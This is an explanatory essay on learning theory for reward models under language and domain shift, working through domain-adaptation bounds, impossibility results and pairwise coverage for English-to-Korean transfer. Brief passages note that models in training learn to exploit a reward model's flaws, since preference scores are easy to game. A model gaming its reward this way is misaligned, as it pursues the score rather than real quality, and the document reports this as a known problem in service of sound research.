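# Generalization bounds for reward models under language and domain shift

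## What is a reward model, and what changes when the language changes?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer. After a large language model's initial training on text, developers use these scores to adjust it toward answers that people find helpful, correct and safe. The scores substitute for human judgments because no team of people could grade every answer that a training run produces. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model has to learn from examples because nobody can write human preferences down as a precise formula. People can provide those examples because they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

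Most of those examples are in English, while people use the resulting language models in many languages. Learning theory addresses this kind of problem with generalization bounds, which are inequalities that cap a model's error on new data in terms of quantities we can measure or are willing to assume. Domain adaptation is the branch of the theory that covers cases where the new data differ systematically from the training data.

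### From preference pairs to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, and an annotator has marked one answer as preferred and the other as rejected. The mark is relative, so both answers may be correct or both wrong, as Lambert notes. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, three to five people compared each pair on a scale from "the first answer is much better" to "the second answer is much better". The team averaged the three votes that agreed most and excluded tied pairs from reward-model training.

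Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a message to a professor, requesting two more days for an essay. Answer A is two plain sentences, a request and a reason. Answer B opens with an apology, uses the professor's full title and runs to three paragraphs. English-speaking annotators prefer A. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links that preference to the scores $r$ of the two answers to prompt $x$:

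$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose annotators chose answer A over answer B, and the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The margin (the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's) is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers A. The penalty that training minimizes is the negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the penalty 1.70, and training would push A's score up and B's down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences between scores.

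Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and scores have no natural zero. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's published recipe for training a language model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one open reward model over several preference datasets. Rejected answers in one dataset averaged 12.08, while preferred answers in another averaged −4.23. These averages don't show that the rejected answers were better, and they warn against comparing scores across datasets.

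The standard test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Ranking error is one minus this share. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent. Accuracy ignores the size of the difference between the two scores, so a pair the model gets right by 0.01 counts as much as one it gets right by 1.5.

In the most common design, developers take a trained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that has a single output. This layer receives a vector $\phi(x,y)$ that represents the prompt and answer, and the score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y) + b$. The margin between answers A and B is then $w \cdot (\phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B))$. Training on English pairs sets the weights $w$ and usually adjusts the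 rest of the network too. The model ranks two Korean answers correctly when the better answer's vector lies further along $w$, the direction learned from English labels.

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) calls this design a classifier reward model and describes two others. One is the implicit reward model, which comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model itself on preference pairs without a separate scorer. The reward is the change in an answer's log-probability due to training, times a constant $\beta$. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives DPO by substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raises the log-probability of A by 5 and lowers that of B by 10, the implied margin is again 1.5. The other is the generative judge, a language model that compares or grades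 answers in words. It can supply a written critique along with the score, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). Domain-adaptation theory fits the classifier design most directly, because that design separates the representation from the rule that computes a score from it.

### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, write the quantity to maximize as the average of

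$$r(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the model it started from. The second term penalizes drift away from the starting point, here with its own constant $\beta$. Best-of-n selection leaves the language model as it is: the system samples n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

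Researchers also use reward models to filter data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (*When Data is the Algorithm*, 2025) used one to score five open preference datasets. In four of them, it agreed with the marked preference in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. They then used these scores and ratings of prompt quality to assemble a mixture 30 percent smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. With an unreliable reward model, the same procedure would discard good pairs.

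Current training recipes use reward models for less than they once did. Chang and colleagues start reinforcement learning with mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and use a reward model only in the last of eight stages, to score open-ended quality that no program can verify. They put it last because a preference score is the easiest reward to game. The stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6 to 53.0 percent. The reward model now judges largely style, tone and helpfulness, which are plausibly the qualities most sensitive to a change of language.

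### English labels and multilingual networks

Wang and colleagues compare nine general-purpose preference datasets, seven of which contain only English. Their own dataset is one of the two exceptions, but only 8,063 of its 40,476 pairs are multilingual. Those pairs cover 13 languages, with about 840 in Korean.

Cost explains much of this. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs around $500,000 and reports that many teams avoid this expense by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. For a new language, developers also have to find fluent annotators, and NVIDIA used a separate vendor for this. They may have to pay for labels in each language more than once. Wu and colleagues say that developers should ideally collect new preference labels from time to time, because a language model in training learns to exploit the flaws of an old reward model.

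Datasets from public chatbot traffic contain a wider mix of languages. According to *mR3* (2025), one set of 140,000 human votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena covers 126 languages, with 52 percent in English, 10 percent in Polish and 7 percent in Russian. But most languages still make up only a small share. *compar:IA* (2026), which presents the French government's site for collecting French prompts and votes, cites a figure of about 1.5 percent for French in an earlier open collection of chats.

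Developers therefore often train a reward model in one language and apply it in another. The source is the language or domain that has preference labels for training, and the target is the one where the model has to work. The source is usually English.

Multilingual pretraining makes this possible. Before any preference training, the underlying network learns to predict text in many languages, and it comes to process them partly in the same way. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models on text that was 80 percent English and 20 percent Finnish, with different amounts of translated sentence pairs added, including none. In the middle layers of all four, English sentences and their Finnish translations had strongly related representations, and the relationship was about as strong in the model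 without added pairs. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) varied the share of English in a five-language mix from 90 percent down to 20, and also trained a model with no English. They broke the networks' activity down into features and measured how evenly each feature fired across languages. In all their 12-layer models, features in the middle layers fired most evenly, so shared processing does not seem to depend on English dominating the data.

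For a reward model, this means "answers the question" and "gets the facts wrong" may each correspond to a similar direction in the network across languages. Weights learned from English preference pairs can then rank Korean answers too. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) found this kind of transfer in four languages in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*.

The sharing is probably incomplete in the last layer, where a classifier reward model reads its score, because both teams found the layers near the output more language-specific than the middle ones. Preference training may make those layers more or less language-specific. Harrasse and colleagues also traced part of their models' weakness in Arabic to how the tokenizer splits words into fragments, which the first few layers then have to reassemble. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between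 two vectors, can also overstate how much is shared. Leino and Tiedemann found that it was high in the middle layers even for unrelated English and Finnish sentences, because the network places all its representations in a small region.

### One pair, from English into Korean

Translating the student's request and both draft messages into Korean changes the strings completely. If Korean readers also prefer the short message, A, then the inputs have changed but the right answer has not, which is covariate shift. In symbols, with $z$ for the input and $\ell$ for its label, $P(z)$ differs between source and target while $P(\ell \mid z)$ stays the same. The reward model may still fail because it had no Korean labels to learn from, but one scoring rule could be right in both languages, since their preferences don't conflict.

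The proportions of good and bad answers, $P(\ell)$, may also change, which is called label shift. For example, the chatbot might write an acceptable message 80 times in 100 in English but only 50 times in 100 in Korean, because some drafts slip into English or use the wrong level of politeness. Label shift is harder to see in preference pairs, because every pair has exactly one preferred and one rejected answer, but it can show up in how strong the preferences are. In the general, science and code parts of the NVIDIA dataset, labels cluster around a clear preference for one answer or the other, while in the multilingual part they cluster near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect the habits of a different annotation vendor, or easier prompts, so language itself may have little to do with it. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on clear-cut pairs would have to rank many close pairs, where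 a small scoring error can flip the order.

Third, the preferred answer may change. Korean grammar marks respect for the listener, and some Korean readers might find two plain sentences to a professor curt and choose B. Then $P(\ell \mid z)$ itself differs, which is conditional shift. Wu and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that a good English answer remains good in translation, though they acknowledge that judgments may diverge more on culture-dependent tasks.

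An English message and its Korean translation are different input strings, so a scoring rule could consistently prefer message A in English and message B in Korean. But if the network maps both versions of A to one vector and both versions of B to another, any score computed from those vectors ranks the two messages the same way in both languages. That ranking is wrong for one group of readers whenever English and Korean readers disagree about which message is better.

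Shifts of this kind also occur within a single language. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The top-scoring model was right 98.4 percent of the time when the task was to find the answer that stayed on topic, but 66.3 percent when the prompt included an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u". Some of that gap may be due to harder questions rather than a poor match with the training data, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two.

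Comparisons between languages have the same ambiguity. Hong and colleagues report that one widely used reward model is 90.4 percent accurate on an English benchmark and 71.5 percent accurate on its Korean translation. They could measure the Korean accuracy because they had labelled Korean pairs. A developer without such pairs has only the English accuracy, some unlabelled Korean text and the network. What can anyone guarantee about a reward model's accuracy in Korean, given its accuracy in English?

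## What do domain-adaptation bounds say about error in a new domain?

A reward model's accuracy on English does not by itself guarantee any level of accuracy on Korean. The standard domain-adaptation theorems bound the error in the target domain (here, Korean) by the error in the source domain (English) plus two terms. One term measures how differently the models in a class behave on the two kinds of input, and the other measures how much error the best single model in the class would make on both. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) proved the first bound of this form. Many later papers build on the refined version in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010).

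These theorems concern classifiers that output 0 or 1. We can apply them to a reward model if we treat each preference pair as one input, with its two answers in random order, and label it 1 if people prefer the first answer. The reward model outputs 1 if it scores the first answer higher, so its classification error is its ranking error.

### The bound and its proof

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class of models under consideration, for instance every possible setting of one network's weights. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ for the error of model $h$ on the source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for its error on the target. The 2010 bound holds for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$:

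$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda^*.$$

The middle term is a divergence based on disagreement between models. Write $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ for the share of source inputs on which $h$ and $h'$ give different outputs, and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ for the same share on the target. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest gap between these shares that any two models in the class can produce:

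$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big| \varepsilon_S(h,h') - \varepsilon_T(h,h') \big|.$$

If two reward models in the class differ in how they rank 5 percent of English pairs and 25 percent of Korean pairs, the divergence is at least 0.4. This calculation uses no preference labels. The simpler H-divergence, $d_{\mathcal{H}}$, compares how often a single model outputs 1 in each domain. The 2007 paper stated its bound with $d_{\mathcal{H}}$, but the proof compares two models, so it requires the HΔH version.

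The joint-error term is the lowest combined source and target error that any one model in the class can reach, $\lambda^* = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} [\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)]$. If the model that reaches this minimum, $h^*$, misranks 8 percent of English pairs and 12 percent of Korean pairs, then $\lambda^*$ is 0.20.

The proof takes three steps. When $h$ misranks a Korean pair, either $h^*$ misranks it too or the two models disagree on it, so

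$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*).$$

By the definition of the divergence, the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ can grow by at most half the divergence from English to Korean:

$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T).$$

The two models can disagree on an English pair only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where $\lambda^* = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*)$.

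We can also use the inequality to find a lower bound on half the divergence plus $\lambda^*$. The reward model that Hong and colleagues tested had an error of 9.6 percent in English and 28.5 percent on the Korean translation. If those figures are close to the true error rates, the sum must be at least about 0.19, the difference between them, for any class that contains this model.

### Which terms can a developer measure?

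The source error is easy to estimate. With 2,000 held-out English pairs, a fixed model's true error is within about 3 percentage points of its measured error, with 95 percent confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of random samples.

The divergence needs only unlabelled text, but a lot of it. Suppose a developer computes the divergence $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ on $m'$ unlabelled examples from each side. To keep the bound valid with probability at least $1-\delta$, Ben-David and colleagues add

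$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v \log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. They tested their theory on product reviews, with linear classifiers over 1,600 word features ($v = 1{,}601$) and at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product category. At 95 percent confidence the formula then gives about 9, when an error can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take roughly 98 million reviews per category. They left the term out of their own comparison and used the bound only as a guide to how errors should vary. For neural networks the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so the term is hopeless for a reward model with billions of them.

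The divergence is also hard to compute, because it is a maximum over all pairs of models. Researchers usually approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If that classifier errs on a share $e$ of a balanced sample, the estimated H-divergence is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 for a classifier that can only guess and 2 for one that never errs. Training might miss a better classifier, so the estimate can be too low, and an upper bound on error that uses it isn't guaranteed to hold. The estimate may still help to predict accuracy on real text.

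Estimating $\lambda^*$ requires target labels, and the 2010 paper points out that a developer with enough of them to measure it well wouldn't need to adapt a source model. For the reviews, the paper argued that $\lambda^*$ was negligible because a classifier that gives positive words positive weight should work for both books and kitchenware. This argument is weaker for preferences. Annotators disagree even within one language, so every model has some minimum error, which $\lambda^*$ counts twice, once for the source domain and once for the target.

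Later bounds mostly share these problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) listed 25 published bounds in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*. Twenty-two contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, even under favourable assumptions, and none of the 25 papers computed the value of its whole bound.

### The bound for English and Korean

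In the 2010 definition, the divergence ranges from 0 to 2. Half of it reaches its maximum of 1 if the class contains two reward models that rank every English pair the same way and every Korean pair in opposite ways. A large network can easily represent two such models. The first can be any reward model, and the second gives the same scores but reverses their sign when the text is in Korean script. This reverses the ranking of every Korean pair, except ties, and leaves the English rankings unchanged.

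For the reward model with 9.6 percent English error, the bound on Korean error is then 9.6 percent plus 100 percent plus $\lambda^*$. This bound is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. Improving the model's English accuracy doesn't help, because half the divergence alone is 100 percent. Even a bound between 50 and 100 percent would be of little use for ranking, since coin flips get half the pairs right.

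The factor of 2 in the definition of the divergence matters because the bound halves the divergence. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, omit the 2 and call the constant inessential, which is fair for their purposes. But omitting it and still halving the divergence would cap the term at 0.5. The inequality would then fail for a reward model that ranks every English pair correctly and every Korean pair wrongly, if the class also contained a perfect model.

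A smaller class can have a smaller divergence. Zhao and colleagues note that a class containing only constant functions has an H-divergence of 0 between any two distributions, while the divergence for the class of all functions measures every difference between them. The class of linear scores over a frozen representation falls between these extremes, and it may contain no pair of models that agree throughout English and disagree throughout Korean. But restricting the class cannot lower $\lambda^*$, because it leaves fewer models that could do well in both languages.

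A vacuous bound is an upper limit on error that is too high to exclude any error rate, so the actual error may still be small. The divergence takes the worst pair of models in the class, including the sign-flipping model, which there is no reason to expect from ordinary training on English preferences. The model from Hong and colleagues ranked 71.5 percent of the Korean pairs correctly, even though its error bound was above 100 percent.

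The 2007 paper has an early example of this. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label words with their parts of speech on *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared the original features with two projections of them into 200 dimensions, one random and one from structural correspondence learning, a method that relates words in the two domains through features common to both.

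| Representation | Training loss on news | Estimated divergence (maximum 2) | Tagging error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, half the divergence alone contributes 0.90 to the bound on error, yet the tagger labeled about three in four words correctly. The random projection removed nearly all the divergence, but also much of the information needed for tagging. The representation with both low divergence and low training loss gave the best result, as the bound would suggest. The comparison is loose because the bound covers two-way classification and this task had many tags, but the pattern supports using the bound's terms as a guide even when their sum is too large to guarantee anything.

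### Discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalized the divergence to other measures of error. For a loss $L$, such as the absolute difference between two scores, the discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(S,T) = \max_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big| L_S(h,h') - L_T(h,h') \big|,$$

where $L_S(h,h')$ is the average loss between the two models' outputs on the source. If the loss just counts disagreements, this equals half the HΔH-divergence, so it also reaches 1 in the English–Korean case.

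Their bound differs in how it handles the best achievable error. Let $h_S^*$ be the best model for the source and $h_T^*$ the best for the target. For any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality,

$$L_T(h) \le L_T(h_T^*) + L_S(h,h_S^*) + L_S(h_S^*,h_T^*) + \mathrm{disc}_L(S,T).$$

Suppose annotators disagree so much that the lowest error any model can reach is 25 percent in each language, and the same model reaches it in both. For that model, the bound is 25 percent plus the discrepancy. The Ben-David bound is 75 percent plus the same discrepancy, because it counts the unavoidable error three times, once in the source error and twice in $\lambda^*$. Neither bound is always tighter, but the difference could be large for noisy labels such as preferences. Estimating the terms that involve $h_T^*$ still requires target labels.

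For some simple classes, a developer can compute the discrepancy exactly. With squared loss and linear scores whose weight vectors have length at most 1, it equals four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the two domains' second-moment matrices (the averages of $\phi\phi^\top$ over each domain's representations). Computing it requires only unlabelled text. However, squared loss violates the triangle inequality, so this discrepancy can't be used in the bound above. Mansour and colleagues prove separate guarantees for squared loss, but these concern errors in predicted numbers, whereas a reward model's accuracy depends on the order of its scores.

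### Wasserstein distance

The HΔH-divergence can be at its maximum even when the source and target inputs lie very close together, as long as some pair of models makes different predictions on all inputs from one domain and the same predictions on all inputs from the other. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ accounts for how close the inputs are. It is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

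Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, proved that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + 2K\,W_1(S,T) + \lambda^*$$

for classes in which every model is $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the output by at most $Kt$. The outputs here are numbers between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the first answer is better, and the error is the average gap between output and label. The proof follows the one above. The gap $|h - h'|$ between two such models changes by at most $2K$ per unit of distance, so their average disagreement can differ by at most $2K\,W_1$ between source and target. This replaces half the divergence.

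Suppose a network places every Korean input within 0.01 of its English translation, and the two datasets have the same content. A sensitive enough classifier might still separate the languages perfectly. But $W_1$ is at most 0.01, so with $K = 5$ the middle term is at most 0.1.

This error bound is more useful when $K$ is small. Shen and colleagues argue that $K$ will not be too large, because developers usually regularize a network's weights. That seems optimistic for deep networks. The simplest way to bound $K$ is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of all the layers, and 30 layers with a constant of 1.5 each give about 190,000. The error bound is more promising if the hypothesis class includes only the final layer and $W_1$ is measured between representations. In that case, $\lambda^*$ is small only if one final layer can rank responses correctly in both languages from those representations,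 which a small $W_1$ does not ensure.

This paper, like the others, uses the bound to motivate a training method and does not compute the bound's value. When networks were trained to reduce $W_1$ between categories of Amazon reviews, average accuracy over twelve source–target combinations rose from 77.8 to 82.4 percent.

### Importance weighting

Weighting each source example by how common it is in the target relative to the source, $w(z) = p_T(z)/p_S(z)$, avoids both the divergence and $\lambda^*$, because the weighted source error equals the target error exactly. Suppose 10 percent of source prompts and 40 percent of target prompts concern code, and a reward model's error is 30 percent on code and 10 percent on everything else. Its source error is 12 percent. Code examples get a weight of 4 and the others a weight of two thirds, so the weighted source error is 18 percent, the same as the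 target error.

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, meaning that the right answer for each input is the same in both domains. It also assumes overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can occur in the source. Breitholtz and Johansson tested it under these conditions, alongside three other bounds, with neural networks on images of digits and on X-rays. In their standard form, all four bounds exceeded 1, so they were uninformative. The researchers then fitted a reference network on part of the training data and bounded the error using the distance between the final network and this reference. This made some of the bounds informative, and importance weighting gave the tightest one that a developer could estimate.

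Overlap fails almost completely across languages. A Korean string has a probability near zero in English data, so its weight is enormous or undefined, while English strings get a weight of about zero. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (Bouvier, Very et al., 2020) describes unbounded weights as a general problem for text and images. Having a few Korean examples in the source doesn't change much. About 840 of the 40,476 pairs in NVIDIA's dataset are Korean. If the target were all Korean, each of these would get a weight of around 48 and the rest would get zero, so the developer would in effect be training on the Korean pairs alone.

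Choosing weights to minimize the discrepancy has the same limitation. Mansour and colleagues show that if the hypothesis class can single out a region with no source examples, the discrepancy under any weighting is at least the fraction of target examples in that region. When the target text is all Korean and the labeled text is all English, that fraction is 1.

A developer could instead compute the weights from representations, which may overlap even when the strings do not. But covariate shift then has to hold for the representations, meaning that an English pair and a Korean pair with the same representation must have the same right answer. A developer cannot confirm this from unlabelled text. The divergence bounds do not require overlap, as *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes, but they include the term $\lambda^*$ instead.

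### Which assumptions are enough?

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid these terms by making better use of unlabelled target text. They considered three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small $\lambda^*$.

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee low target error? |
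|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small $\lambda^*$ | No |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Small divergence and small $\lambda^*$ | Yes, if the class also fits the source well |

Both negative results show that, for any learning algorithm and any finite amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, there is a problem that satisfies the two assumptions but gives the algorithm at least a 50 percent chance of a target error of 50 percent or more. The positive result follows from the 2010 bound and doesn't need covariate shift.

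The proofs construct two possible worlds in which the algorithm receives the same data. For example, Korean readers might share English readers' preferences in the first world and prefer the opposite answer in every pair in the second, while the English labels and the unlabelled Korean text are the same in both. A reward model that misranks 10 percent of Korean pairs in the first world then misranks 90 percent in the second. Any model's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100 percent, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more.

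Covariate shift is a very weak assumption here. It holds in both worlds because no string belongs to both languages, so no input has conflicting labels. If the model class can tell the languages apart, it contains a good model for either world, so $\lambda^*$ is small, but the divergence is at its maximum. If the representation hides the language, the divergence is small, but in the world of opposite preferences no single model can fit the preferences of both groups of readers, so $\lambda^*$ is large.

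The second world is an absurd description of Korean readers, but more unlabelled Korean text can't rule it out. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that does, and that assumption has to be about how preferences in the two languages are related.

Reweighting can also increase the error on the target. In one of the paper's examples, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each model outputs 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. For one choice of the example's parameter, source inputs are spread evenly and have label 1, except that those between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0. The target covers only the range from 0.9 to 1. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which is wrong on a tenth of the source and gives 0 throughout the target. Reweighting concentrates the weight on source examples above 0.9, so the model outputs 1 throughout the target. Given the same data, reweighting cuts the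 target error from 100 percent to 0 if the target labels are all 1, and raises it from 0 to 100 percent if they are all 0.

Stronger assumptions can make adaptation possible, but it may still require impractical amounts of data. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that even under very strong assumptions, the required sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and for text that number is enormous. They also found settings where most of the sample can be unlabelled target data, which is much cheaper to collect.

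The impossibility theorems no longer apply once a developer has some target labels. Ben-David and colleagues also bounded the error of models trained on a weighted mix of source and target examples. Let $A$ be the sum of half the measured divergence, the sampling term and $\lambda^*$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is lowest with no weight on the source data once there are about $v/A^2$ labelled target examples. In their illustration, $v = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, so the threshold is around 3,130 examples, however much source data there is. For a linear score over a 4,096-number representation and $A = 1$, the same formula gives about 4,100 Korean pairs, roughly five times the 840 in NVIDIA's dataset. With only 840 Korean pairs and tens of thousands of English ones, most of the weight under the formula still goes to the English pairs.

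## How do the bounds change for a model that ranks pairs of answers?

The classifier bounds treat a preference pair as a single input with a label of 0 or 1. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the difference between the two scores decides the ranking. We can use this structure to identify which kinds of pairs the training data prepare a reward model to rank. It also makes some differences between languages harmless.

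### Sampling error and coverage

Even without a change of language, a reward model learns its weights from a limited number of pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the resulting error for a linear score over a fixed representation. They assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with some true weights $w^*$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the vectors of the two answers in training pair $i$, and let $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the learned weights $\hat w$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

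$$\sqrt{(\hat w - w^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat w - w^*)} \;\le\; C \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the representation, $n$ is the number of pairs, $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the margins that the model class allows.

The left side is the root-mean-square error of the margin over the training pairs, so it gives little weight to errors in directions where the training answers hardly differ. If the right side is $\epsilon$, the error in the margin for a new pair whose vectors differ by $u$ is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}$, which is large when $u$ points in a direction that the training pairs rarely cover.

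Suppose the representation has two entries, one for factual accuracy and one for politeness. English answers often differ in accuracy (variance 1) but differ little in politeness (variance 0.01). If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound on the margin error is 0.1 for a new pair that differs by one unit in accuracy, but $0.1/\sqrt{0.01} = 1$ for a pair that differs by one unit in politeness. Because the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the developer would need 100 times as many similar pairs to reduce the politeness bound to 0.1.

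This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true weights on accuracy and politeness are (1, 1) and the learned weights are (1.05, 0.2). The root-mean-square margin error on English pairs is only 0.09. But for a Korean pair in which the preferred answer is 0.3 lower on accuracy and 0.5 higher on politeness, the true margin is 0.2 and the learned margin is −0.215, so the reward model picks the wrong answer.

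A developer can compute $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u$ for Korean pairs without Korean labels, because it depends only on the representations. Zhu and colleagues suggest using it to choose new comparisons by finding pairs whose difference the existing data cover poorly. That seems a sensible way to spend a small Korean annotation budget.

Coverage matters more once a system selects the answer with the highest score, as best-of-n selection does. The same paper constructs an example with four possible answers in which this rule loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. A more cautious rule subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers in poorly covered directions, and its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ here is the number of comparisons.

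The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With a representation of 4,096 numbers, the 40,476 pairs in NVIDIA's dataset and margins of up to 5, $\gamma$ is about 0.0066 and the right side is roughly 48 times $C$. Because margins cannot exceed 5, the bound is uninformative unless $C$ is very small. The comparison between directions is more useful than the bound's absolute value.

The bound also assumes that the same $w^*$ is right for both languages. Without such an assumption, even unlimited English data guarantee nothing about Korean. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, make no assumption about how scores depend on a representation. They show that if the model class contains scores that reproduce the true preference probabilities, Bradley–Terry training on unlimited data recovers those probabilities for almost every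 pair that the training distribution can produce. A purely English distribution produces no Korean pairs, so the theorem doesn't cover how the model ranks them.

### A transfer bound for ordered pairs

We can also bound the change in a fixed reward model's error between languages. Pairwise accuracy is awkward for this, because it jumps when a margin crosses zero. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use a smooth alternative, the sigmoid error:

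$$\varepsilon^{\sigma}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big)\big],$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. This is the average probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the wrong choice. A pair with a margin of 1.5 contributes 0.18, and a misranked pair contributes at least 0.5. The ranking error is therefore at most twice the sigmoid error.

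Suppose the score is $K$-Lipschitz in the representation. Take an English pair and a Korean pair, and let $t$ be the distance between their preferred answers plus the distance between their rejected answers.

1. Each score changes by at most $K$ times the distance its answer moves, so the margin changes by at most $Kt$.
2. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds ¼, so the pair's contribution to the sigmoid error changes by at most $Kt/4$.
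3. Matching English and Korean pairs in the way that makes the average $t$ smallest gives the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of ordered pairs.

The result is

$$\varepsilon^{\sigma}_T(r) \le \varepsilon^{\sigma}_S(r) + \frac{K}{4}\, W_1\big(P_S^{+-}, P_T^{+-}\big),$$

where $P^{+-}$ is the joint distribution of the preferred and rejected answers' representations, in that order. With $K = 2$ and a distance of 0.2, the sigmoid error can rise by at most 0.1. If it is 0.15 in English, it is at most 0.25 in Korean, which limits the ranking error only to 50 percent, no better than coin flips.

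Using margins can give a tighter bound. If a Korean pair is misranked, either the matching English pair had a margin below some threshold $m$, or the margin moved by at least $m$. By Markov's inequality, the second case covers at most a fraction $K W_1/m$ of pairs. With the same $K$ and distance and $m = 2$, that is 20 percent. If 15 percent of English pairs have margins below 2, the Korean ranking error is at most 35 percent. A reward model that separates English answers clearly therefore has a tighter bound on its Korean error, unless it gets its larger margins just by scaling up its scores, which raises $K$ by the same factor.

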